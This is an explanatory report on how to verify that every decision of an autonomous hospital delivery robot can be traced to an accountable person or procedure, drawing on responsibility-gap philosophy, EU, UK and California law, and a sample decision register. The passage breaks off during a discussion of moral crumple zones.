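# Verifying That Every Decision of an Autonomous Robot Is Attributable to an Accountable Person or Process

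## What it means for a robot's decision to be attributable

An autonomous robot makes its own decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention (roughly the definition in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018). It makes many of these decisions when nobody is watching or when the person watching has no time to step in. Attributing a decision means using evidence to link it to the person or written procedure it came from. Verifying attribution means showing a skeptic that this evidence exists for the robot's decisions, both before the robot enters service and while it operates.

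Hospitals already run robots of this kind. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles has three Moxi robots, which fetch medication and linen, and Rochester Regional Health in New York has eight (CBS News, 2026). Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center bought three robots of another make to carry medicines from its pharmacy to inpatient units (Dartmouth Health, *Robots deployed at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center will provide faster, safer delivery*). Staff unlock Moxi's drawers by holding a badge to a detector (Medical Xpress, 2022). A remote support team can look through the robot's camera in real time, but the camera does not record (Elevator World, *Hospital Robots Launched in Washington State*), so a person may watch the robot make a decision without leaving any record of having watched.

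A hypothetical robot modelled on these machines carries medicines from a basement pharmacy to the wards. Its software plans the route, and a vision system trained on images detects people in the way. At a locked door, the robot sends a request and a staff member opens it with a badge. A remote supervisor watches several robots at once and can stop any of them. One afternoon, a trolley blocks the main corridor and the software chooses a detour past the physiotherapy rooms. The vision system fails to detect a patient on crutches. The robot clips a crutch and the patient falls.

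### Cause, blame, account, liability and the log

The detour and the missed detection caused the fall. Causation is a fact about the events, and here most of the causal chain was in software. Moral responsibility concerns whom one may fairly blame or ask for a justification. That may be whoever approved the vision system knowing that it was bad at detecting people on crutches, or it may be no one. Accountability is an obligation to explain the decision and bear its consequences. The hospital's head of logistics may have that obligation without having done anything wrong. Legal liability is what the law imposes for the event, such as compensation, an order or a punishment.

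The log holds the badge number of the nurse who opened the door to the physiotherapy corridor, and hers may be the only name an investigator finds, even though she did not choose the detour and could not have known about the vision system's weakness.

It is easy to mistake one of these for another. Ryan (2024) notes in *What's my role?* that people generally consider causing an outcome necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and that causing it need not bring legal responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) divides moral responsibility into being the author of an outcome and being liable to moral sanction for it. Philosophers call the authorship part "attributability", which can be confused with attribution in the engineering sense. The engineering sense requires only a link supported by evidence, and leaves open whether anyone it leads to deserves blame.

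### What counts as a decision, and why every one

A decision here is a choice by the robot's software between actions that would lead to different physical results, such as taking the detour, waiting behind the trolley or releasing a drawer lock. This definition is broader than the class of decisions that interests certifiers most. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) concentrates on safety-critical actions, whose failure could kill people or do significant damage to property or the environment. The broader definition also covers decisions like the detour, which seemed to affect only punctuality until the patient fell.

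Fisher and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour:

- Automatic behaviour follows fixed, prescribed steps. The drawers lock whenever the wheels turn.
- Adaptive behaviour adjusts to feedback from the surroundings. The motor controller slows the robot when a wheel slips on a wet floor.
- Autonomous behaviour rests on the system's own view of its situation at that moment. The software may conclude that a depth sensor is faulty, disregard it and turn back.

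*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes a simpler distinction between automatic systems, which do exactly as programmed, and autonomous ones, which can make choices. This distinction matters less for attribution. Somebody wrote and approved the rule that locks the drawers, so the rule needs an owner as much as the detour does, although the rule's owner is easier to find.

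How much a human contributes to a decision also varies. Fisher and colleagues describe PACT, an aerospace scale that runs from 0, no autonomy, to 5, full autonomy. At level 4a the system acts once a human approves, at 4b it acts unless a human objects, and at 5b it does everything alone. The hospital robot changes levels within a single trip. Passing the locked door is 4a. The detour is nominally 4b, because the supervisor has a stop button, but in practice it is 5b if she is looking at another robot. A single attribution therefore cannot cover all of the robot's decisions.

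This is one reason to demand attributability for every decision. Another is that harm tends to come from decisions nobody thought worth listing, and a claim restricted to the important ones would have left out the detour. A universal claim is also useful because a single counterexample refutes it. The demand has a precedent in the debate on military robots, where Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept that someone must be responsible for all actions taken in a conflict. In a hospital, requiring a signature for each swerve around a trolley would be absurd, but each class of decisions can have an owner, so that one approved procedure for detours covers all of them.

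### Matthias's responsibility gap

Whether anyone can be responsible for such decisions has been in doubt since Matthias (2004) published *The responsibility gap*. The paper starts from the ordinary view that a person is responsible only if she knew the relevant facts, could freely form a decision and had alternatives to choose from. Conventional machines fit this view well because the operating manual sets out what the machine will do and so passes control to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw.

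Matthias then imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the technician loses the vehicle in a hole. No one is at fault, and society absorbs the loss. In a second version, the vehicle has a program that learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to steer. It also falls into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the choice of route depended on data the vehicle gathered after landing. Matthias makes similar arguments about a learning lift that strands an executive for half an hour and a robot pet that learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody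 had enough control over the particular act to be fairly blamed. Society could give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or it would have to address the gap in its morals and laws.

He also argued that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not settle who is responsible, because that figure does not rule out errors. The same applies to a vision system's test score. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to current AI agents, which no user, developer, deployer or third party completely controls.

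The argument applies only partly to the hospital robot. Nobody can tell from the vision system's internal weights why it missed the crutches. But if the system stopped learning before delivery, somebody chose that version, saw its test results and released it into a hospital where people use crutches. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warning of their dangers, but he set this aside as a separate issue. It is nearly the main issue for verification, because people who lack control over a single output can still control whether and where a component runs, and in which version. His responsibility gap remains widest for machines that keep learning in service.

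### Gaps made by procedures

Later work also uses "responsibility gap" for a problem that can arise without a machine. Suppose three hospital managers decide by secret ballot and majority rule whether the robot may use the physiotherapy corridor, and all three vote yes. Each is a competent adult who knew the facts, but after the accident each can truthfully say that they could not have guaranteed the opposite result. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, give a similar example with a university committee. They distinguish this kind of gap, in which a group procedure leaves no single party responsible, from the older kind, in which the agent one would normally hold responsible lacks moral agency, as an AI system often does. They call a procedure gap-free if, for every outcome, at least one party could at some point have prevented it alone.

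Several people can also be responsible for the same outcome, which obscures what each of them has to answer for. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) examines this problem.

The managers' gap is a design flaw that the hospital can fix by changing who decides. No redesign of the committee would help with the gap Matthias described. From here on, "responsibility gap" on its own means the procedural kind, and Matthias's is the older sense of the term.

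### Accepting responsibility in advance

One reply to Matthias is that somebody can agree beforehand to answer for the machine. Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, call this a "blank check". The person who activates a robot publicly accepts responsibility for whatever follows, including the results of the robot's own decisions. They first proposed this for military commanders and now extend it to all robots. Moral responsibility usually falls on whoever caused the harm, but here it falls on the person who vouched for the robot that caused it. They argue that the acceptance is voluntary, that it comes before anyone knows the outcome, and that it gives the person reason to hesitate before activating the robot.

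Many philosophers object that blame requires fault. If the head of logistics signed for the robot, checked everything she should have checked and was unlucky, her signature does not make her guilty of wrongdoing. That seems right about blame, but it does not remove her duty to explain. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, whether or not she was at fault. A lorry driver who blamelessly runs over a child still owes the family an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed. Proof of due care can still spare him blame. On this view, the problem with AI is an abundance of answerable people rather than a responsibility gap. Kiener concedes that this argument is not conclusive and that most philosophers do not recognise this form of responsibility.

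Champagne and Tonkens's argument applies only partly to companies, because it rests in part on the fact that humans feel pain and care what others think, and companies do neither. However, a company can explain the decision, pay compensation and withdraw the robot, and it will usually still exist after the employee who signed has left.

An auditor can check that someone accepted accountability in advance, because the acceptance is dated and signed, but cannot check in the same way whether blaming them would be fair. Verification should therefore establish accountability. The accountable owner is the person or organisation that must explain a decision and bear its consequences.

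### From the component to someone who can answer

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report that grew out of a 30-person workshop, lists accountability among the requirements for real-world systems. Under this requirement, anyone who examines a system must be able to trace its actions and decisions to the "components, functions, or processes" behind them, and so find evidence of how and why an outcome came about. The report calls for this traceability to support diagnosis and improvement, assurance, incident investigation and the allocation of responsibility. It adds that designers must first identify the audience, which may be a regulator, a user, an injured third party or another autonomous system, and that the form of the account may vary accordingly.

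After the fall, such a trace might end at one version of the vision system and one function of the route planner. That is what a repair team needs, but it gives the patient nobody to question. AI systems are not legal persons or, in the framework of *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, moral agents, so they can have tasks but no duties. Vera Hoffmann-Kolss, a philosopher speaking in the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), says that to be responsible, a system would have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions, and she does not believe current systems are. A component can produce a record, but no one can oblige it to justify its actions or meaningfully penalize it.

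The trace must therefore continue past the component to whoever configured or approved it. The word "processes" in the requirement is ambiguous. It can mean running software, which has to be traced further like any other component, or a documented process, meaning a written and versioned procedure with a named approver, which already leads to a person.

Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, build this further link into a formal model. The model contains components, events, accounts (logs or testimony) and principals, who are people or legal entities such as companies. A principal is *informed* about a component if she has an account of something it did, and *responsible* for it if she is informed and could also take some corrective action. From these, they define three notions of accountability, taken from a psychology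 review by Hall, a social science survey by Lindberg and the RACI charts that organisations use to assign roles. They apply them to a simplified version of the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, filling gaps in the facts with assumptions.

| Notion | When it holds | Result in the car example |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Some principal is informed about component *c* | The chassis and the AI software both count as accountable |
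| Lindberg | Principal *p* is informed about *c*, and either is responsible for *c* or helped to construct it | The safety driver for the chassis, Uber for the AI software |
| RACI | Some component *c* caused event *e*, and *p* is responsible for *c* | Uber for the collision |

The driver's place in the table depends on the assumption that she could always have braked in time. As Kacianka and Pretschner point out, she first had to notice the pedestrian. If only the car's laser sensor did, she could have done nothing and is no longer accountable under Lindberg's notion. The result under Hall's notion stays the same, because it requires only that some log exists, whatever its quality. Likewise, the hospital supervisor's stop button makes her responsible only if she could have seen the patient in time. The nurse's badge number may be all the record that Hall's notion needs, even though it helps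 nobody. Kacianka and Pretschner doubt that there is one right definition and ask developers to state which they use. For a robot among patients, a definition that a log alone can satisfy is too weak. The decision's owner must also have had the power to do something about it.

The claim to verify is that, for every decision the robot's software can make in service, there is evidence that links the decision to the person or documented process it came from. The evidence must also link that person or process to a named accountable owner with the authority to change or forbid decisions of that class, and an independent party must be able to check it.

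The work starts with the law, which determines part of what the hospital must record and who is accountable. The hospital and the manufacturer then list the robot's decisions, name an owner for each class, and check the possible sequences of decisions for outcomes that no one is accountable for. The next steps are proofs about the decision software, a record that nobody can alter without detection, and a method for tracing a harm such as the patient's fall back through that record. Learned components and decisions made at runtime make all of these steps harder and need separate treatment before anyone can judge whether the claim holds.

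## What the law requires to be recorded, and who must answer

For a hospital in the European Union, the main law on its robot's records is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, which assumed that a moving machine has a driver or operator responsible for its movement and made no provision for a machine without one. A marked-up draft of the new rules from the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) gives this gap as one reason for the reform. Other reasons were software updates that change a machine's behaviour after its sale, and doubts about whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning beforehand.

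A robot that reached the EU market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 may stay on sale. The new recording duties therefore do not apply to a robot delivered to a hospital in December 2026, and the hospital would have to obtain equivalent records by contract.

### What the robot has to record

Annex III of the Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, includes two recording duties.

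The control system of any machine must keep a "tracing log" of data about interventions and of each version of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market or into service. The log must remain available for five years after the upload. The hospital robot's log would show, for example, that a new version of the person-detection software replaced the old one three weeks before the patient fell.

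The other is a decision record, required only for machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour or logic and are designed to work at different levels of autonomy. These machines must record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their software-based safety systems and retain it for one year after collection. This is the closest the Regulation comes to requiring a record of what a robot decided.

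A record limited to safety functions would still miss the detour. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Detecting people in the robot's path fits this definition, but choosing another corridor because a trolley blocks the usual one fits only if the manufacturer uses route choice to keep the robot away from vulnerable patients. The hospital could therefore have data on the detector in the seconds before the fall but none on why the robot was in that corridor.

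Even for the detector, it is unclear what the record must contain. "Data on the decision-making process" could mean camera images and confidence scores, or only the commands to slow down and stop. A missed detection produces no command, so a record of commands alone would have no entry for it.

It is also uncertain whether the duty to keep a decision record applies to this robot, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The robot's vision system learned from images but stopped learning before delivery. On a narrow reading, behaviour that no longer changes is not self-evolving, and the manufacturer owes no decision record. The ordinary meaning of the term supports this reading, as does the mention of a machine's "learning phase" in section 1.2.1. On a broad reading, the term covers any behaviour that came from training. The best argument for the broad reading is that the narrow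 one leaves the duty with very little to apply to, because the same section forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules where this could lead to a hazard. That rules out much of the learning a safety system might do while in use.

The European Commission is writing a guide to the Regulation, but it does not yet help here. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page from a software vendor, the Commission's expert group endorsed a chapter that covers the version log on 5 November 2026, but the drafts on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished on 11 November. The guide will not be binding. A hospital that wants the decision record should ask for it in the purchase contract, whichever reading turns out to be right.

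Section 1.1.9 requires the robot to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and to provide this information at all times in an easily accessible form. The robot must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not. After the fall, an investigator could use these records to establish which version was running and whether anyone had altered the settings. Attribution also needs the name of the person who approved the change, but the Regulation does not require the evidence to include it. The Regulation requires adequate protection of critical software and data against corruption but leaves the technical design of the log to the manufacturer.

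### Who may see the records

The same restriction applies to the version log and the decision record. They exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with Annex III when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation gives the injured patient, the hospital, its insurer and the nurse whose badge number is in the door log no right to read either record. An authority that obtains the records must respect the confidentiality of personal data and trade secrets, except for trade secrets whose disclosure is in the public interest. Duties to provide information under criminal law still apply.

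The word "exclusively" probably limits the manufacturer's duty without forbidding other uses of the data. Section 1.2.1 does not prevent a hospital from buying the robot on condition that it receives its own copy of the data. But a manufacturer that wanted to refuse could cite the word, so it is safer to settle the question before delivery than after an accident.

The patient may be able to obtain the data through the courts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the party liable, but the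 manufacturer may discard the decision record after one year. A patient who sues in the second year could therefore win an order for data that no longer exists.

### Who answers under the Regulation

The manufacturer has most of the duties. It must draw up technical documentation and keep it for at least ten years. It must give authorities the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. It must put its name and a single point of contact on the robot. If the manufacturer has reason to believe that the robot does not comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall the robot. Member states set the penalties, which may be criminal for serious infringements.

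This gives the patient the name of an organisation, which a component trace does not. But the manufacturer answers for the product's conformity, and the Regulation does not require anyone to list the robot's decisions or name an owner for each class of decision. It also has little to do with the hospital's own choices, such as letting the robot use a corridor where people walk on crutches. A hospital takes on the manufacturer's duties if it makes a "substantial modification", but the definition is narrow. It covers only changes that the manufacturer did not plan and that create or increase a risk requiring new guards or protective devices, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Adding a corridor to the robot's map would rarely qualify.

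The Regulation does require one document that helps identify who must answer for the detour: the instructions for an autonomous mobile machine, which must specify its intended travel, working areas and danger zones. A self-evolving machine must also not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". If the physiotherapy corridor is inside the permitted area, whoever put it there, or their organisation, is the obvious candidate to answer for the detour. If it is outside, the manufacturer has to explain why the robot could enter it.

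### The supervisor's limited powers

The Regulation defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, but Section 3.2.4 gives her too little control to be held accountable for everything the robot does. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it may only let her remotely stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. She may do these only when she can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. She cannot choose another route. The robot must still perform its own safety functions while carrying out her order.

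She must receive information that gives her a complete and accurate view of the robot's operation and movement, and alerts about dangerous or unforeseen situations that need her intervention. The robot must be unable to operate unless the supervisory function is active. But the Regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so she does not have to watch one robot continuously.

Under the test that Kacianka and Pretschner use, responsibility requires the power to take corrective action. The supervisor's only corrective action is to stop the robot, so she can reasonably answer for ignoring an alert but not for the choice of corridor. A job description that made her "responsible for the robot" would assign her decisions that the European Union does not allow her to make. When the hospital names owners, it must separately determine whether she could have stopped the robot in time.

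There may also be no record of what she did. Section 3.2.4 does not require the robot to log its alerts or her orders. Pressing the stop button seems unlikely to count as an "intervention" that belongs in the version log, because section 1.1.9 uses that word for interventions in hardware and software, and the Commission's experts cover the log in the same chapter as protection against corruption. So the hospital could comply with the law and still be unable to show whether the robot had alerted her before the fall.

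### The AI Act's duties and the move of machinery

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires systems it classifies as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use (Article 12). The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).

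The provider and the deployer also share the duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer's duty is the most useful for attribution because it makes the hospital choose particular people and give them real power. Similarly, Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

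Until July 2026, the AI Act's logging and oversight duties were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machines, alongside the Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, and the logging and oversight articles are not among them. Those that do apply are chiefly the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and amendments and final provisions.

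The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French occupational risk body, the change should spare manufacturers a separate assessment under each law. The briefing describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them, and adds that the outcome depends on what the delegated acts contain.

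They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 and 14, and its articles on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, but they need not reflect Article 26. The robot would therefore have to be capable of human oversight, but the hospital would have no matching duty to assign that oversight to anyone. The Commission seems unlikely to close this gap by itself, because the Machinery Regulation mainly binds manufacturers, importers and distributors, and a hospital that only uses a robot is none of these. Member states could do more, since the Regulation lets them set rules to protect people where machines are in use.

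The unresolved meaning of "self-evolving" also affects which safety components are high-risk under the AI Act. A safety component is high-risk only if the product law also requires an outside body to assess it. The Machinery Regulation requires this for safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. Ordinary devices for detecting people fall into a different category, and their manufacturers can often assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer that persuaded the authorities that its frozen vision system was not self-evolving might therefore avoid both the decision record in 2027 and the new AI requirements in 2028.

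Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, follow a different timetable. FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the duties that will apply to them from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. Until the delegated acts apply, the hospital can rely on the version log, perhaps the decision record, and whatever its contract adds.

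### Three other ways to name who answers

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a responsible party to be identified before a vehicle drives itself. The government authorises a vehicle only if it has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which takes general responsibility for how it drives. If no one on board is in a position to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. If someone is, that person is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while its self-driving feature is on. The immunity ends if the vehicle asks the user to take over and the allotted time runs out, and it does not cover matters such as insurance.

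The immunity is the part most worth copying, because it stops blame from falling by default on the nearest person, which in the hospital would be the nurse with the badge or the supervisor with the stop button. The Act also makes it an offence for a responsible company to give false safety information or withhold it, which gives the company a reason to report honestly. Under a separate 2018 statute, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The full scheme still needs secondary legislation, and in June 2025 the government gave the second half of 2027 as its target.

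California assigns responsibility after the event. When a driverless car makes an illegal turn, a police officer has no driver to ticket. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 statute that took effect on 1 July 2026, the officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company behind the car, which the statute calls the manufacturer. The company must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend its permit. Nobody has to know which component made the decision or who approved it, so the notice is quick to issue and hard to evade. But it identifies only the company, and an investigator would still have to find the decision and whoever was responsible for it within the company.

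California also has a more specific recording rule than the EU. An older provision of its Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle to store the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision in read-only form, and the data must be kept for three years. For the hospital robot, 30 seconds of data would probably show the crutches and the missed detection, but might well not cover the choice of the detour.

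States in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have taken a third approach, insisting on human responsibility in general terms. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and concern systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. In 2019 the convention's member states endorsed eleven guiding principles. One requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons throughout the weapon's life cycle, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. These principles rule out ending a trace at a piece of software. But they are not binding, they do not specify which human must answer, and they do not require a log that could settle the question afterwards.

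States have not yet agreed to go further. Just before the end of the convention's review conference in Geneva, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on them in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the convention works by consensus, and Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers prevented a mandate. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether it is binding only when the drafting ends. The ICRC regretted the result, while the Swiss presidency called it a "significant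 step forward".

The British approach is the best model for a hospital. Before the first delivery, the hospital and the manufacturer can agree in writing which of them answers for each class of decision and which staff are not answerable. None of the rules below requires that much detail.

| Rule | What must be recorded | Who answers | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, version log | Interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | Manufacturer | Five years after the upload | National authority, on reasoned request |
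| EU Machinery Regulation, decision record | Data on safety-related decision-making, for self-evolving machines only | Manufacturer | One year after collection | National authority, on reasoned request |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (machinery only through delegated acts, due by 2 August 2028) | Events during the system's lifetime | Provider for design, deployer for use | At least six months | Provider and deployer for the logs they hold; authorities on request |
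| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to regulations and authorisation conditions | Authorised self-driving entity, or licensed operator for its own duties | No single period in the Act | Regulators and incident inspectors; others as regulations allow |
| California vehicle rules | Notice of an alleged violation; sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | The company behind the car | Three years for collision data | Department of Motor Vehicles for the notice; no general right for injured people in these provisions |
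| UN guiding principles on autonomous weapons | Nothing | Humans in a chain of command, with no role specified | No period | No rule |

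## Listing the robot's decisions and naming an owner for each

The hospital and the manufacturer can record their agreement in a decision register, a table with one row for each class of decision. Each row gives the decision's owner, the owner's authority, the limits and the evidence. Most of the later checks depend on the register, because a log entry can be traced to an owner only if somebody has already named one.

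### How finely to divide the decisions

A register with a row for every motor command is too detailed. The robot's motor controller may issue hundreds of commands a second, and nobody approved any of them individually or could say anything useful about one. A row for each mission, such as "take antibiotics to Ward 6", is too broad. That trip includes choosing a corridor, detecting people, getting through a door and unlocking a drawer, and the pharmacist who can answer for the drawer probably knows nothing about the detector.

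A workable rule is to put two choices in the same class if they can do the same kind of harm and the same person or body set their rules. Swerving left and swerving right can therefore share a row. Swerving around a trolley and taking a detour need separate rows, even though both avoid an obstacle. A bad swerve scrapes a wall, whereas a bad detour takes the robot among patients whom nobody expected it to meet. The manufacturer also wrote the rules for swerving, while the hospital drew the map for detours.

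The hospital and the manufacturer can find the decisions by going through the software's branch points, settings and alarms, and then walking the routes with ward staff, who know things like when patients practise walking in the corridor. Settings are easy to miss because they do not look like decisions. For example, the time the robot waits behind a trolley before trying another route is a number in a file, but it affects how often the robot passes the physiotherapy rooms.

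The list will probably still be incomplete, so the register needs a final row for decisions that no other row covers. When the robot faces one, it stops and calls for help, and the manufacturer's safety director is accountable for that default. This row also needs limits, because a robot that blocks a fire door when it stops is a hazard.

### Six rows for the hospital robot

The entries below are invented, but they have the level of detail that an auditor could check.

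| Decision | Trigger | Owner | Source of authority | Limits | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a detour, wait or turn back | Usual corridor blocked for 60 seconds | Hospital's head of logistics | Detour procedure, with the chief operating officer as approver | Corridors and hours on the approved map | Review the map with each department every three months | Map version, review minutes, route log |
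| Slow down or keep going | Something appears in the robot's path | Manufacturer's safety director | Release approval for the detector version | Lighting and walking aids included in the tests | Test with people on crutches; tell the hospital about known weaknesses | Test report, detector version, sensor data |
| Request entry at a locked door or go round | Route reaches a locked door | Hospital's head of security | Access policy | No isolation rooms or operating theatres | Keep the list of permitted doors current | Request, badge number, time |
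| Unlock a drawer or keep it locked | Someone holds a badge to the drawer | Chief pharmacist | Medicines policy | Authorised staff on the receiving ward | Remove leavers from the access list within a day | Badge number, drawer, time, access list |
| Continue, turn back or stop after a sensor fault | Sensor readings disagree | Manufacturer's safety director | Fault-handling specification | No travel among patients without a working detector | Review all fault reports monthly | Fault code, software version, action taken |
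| Alert the supervisor or carry on alone | Robot touches something or cannot move for two minutes | Manufacturer's head of remote support | Supervision agreement with the hospital | At most six robots per supervisor | Staff each shift so that someone answers alerts within 20 seconds | Alert and answer times, shift roster |

The owners here are job posts, so the register must also record who held each post and when. The hospital must keep old versions of it too, because an investigator needs to know who owned the detour on the day the patient fell.

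The duty column is the easiest to fill in badly, because a duty such as "ensure safe operation" is too vague to check a person's conduct against. "Review the map with the physiotherapy department every three months" is specific enough to check.

The nurse who opened the door appears only in the evidence column, as a badge number. It helps to add a note that staff who open doors for the robot are not accountable for where it goes.

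### Four tests of an owner

Writing a name in the register does not make that person a suitable owner. She should pass four tests, each of which an auditor can check:

- Authority: her organisation has given her the right to set, change or forbid this class of decision. The auditor asks for the document that delegates it.
- Knowledge: she understands what the robot does in these situations and how it is likely to fail. The auditor asks her to explain, without help, what happens when the robot meets someone on crutches.
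- Power: she can actually change or stop the decisions. The auditor asks her to withdraw a corridor and times how long the robot continues to use it.
- Acceptance: she has agreed to the role, in writing, before the robot makes decisions under it.

The authority to change what a robot does and the power to do so often belong to different people. The head of logistics may be entitled to close a corridor to the robot but have to wait three weeks for the manufacturer to edit the map. The remote supervisor can stop the robot at once but has no say over the map. Neither is yet a good owner for the detour. The simplest remedy is to give the head of logistics a way to close corridors herself.

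The person named as the owner of detour decisions controls them as a class, in advance, so she does not need the control over each detour that Matthias found missing.

The tests of knowledge and acceptance resemble a condition from the debate on autonomous weapons. That debate produced the principle of "meaningful human control", and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it precisely enough for designers to use. They propose two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet both of these requirements:

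- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

The idea comes from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory of responsibility requires people to have taken responsibility for the mechanism by which they decide. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision. Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she could control whether she drank before driving. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot who will depend on automatic collision avoidance should check beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he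 should, and that its designers must not make this check unreasonably hard. In the hospital, the manufacturer would have to give the head of logistics test results that she can understand.

The same person must meet both requirements. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do, no one satisfies the tracing condition. The hospital could easily end up in this position if the manufacturer's engineers know that the detector often misses people on crutches, but the head of logistics signs the detour procedure without knowing this. Every row of the register would have an owner, but nobody who accepted responsibility for sending the robot past the physiotherapy rooms would have understood the danger.

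Requiring her to know is not enough to fix this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about generals. An official procedure may require them to assess a weapon's accuracy, ability to comply with the law, vulnerability to tampering and much else, even if nobody is able to do all this.

The condition is less clear about acceptance. It requires only that someone be *in a position* to understand that others may hold them responsible. The programmers in the example could presumably understand this, but they don't feel that it applies to them. An auditor cannot measure that feeling, so the register uses a dated acceptance instead, which is cruder but checkable. The condition also omits authority and the power to change the system, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing should ensure there are people able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. The register makes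 authority and power explicit.

### When the nearest worker takes the blame

If nobody names an owner for a decision beforehand, people tend to pick one afterwards, often the person who was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

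One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency cooling water pumps, and newspapers blamed human error for the accident. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

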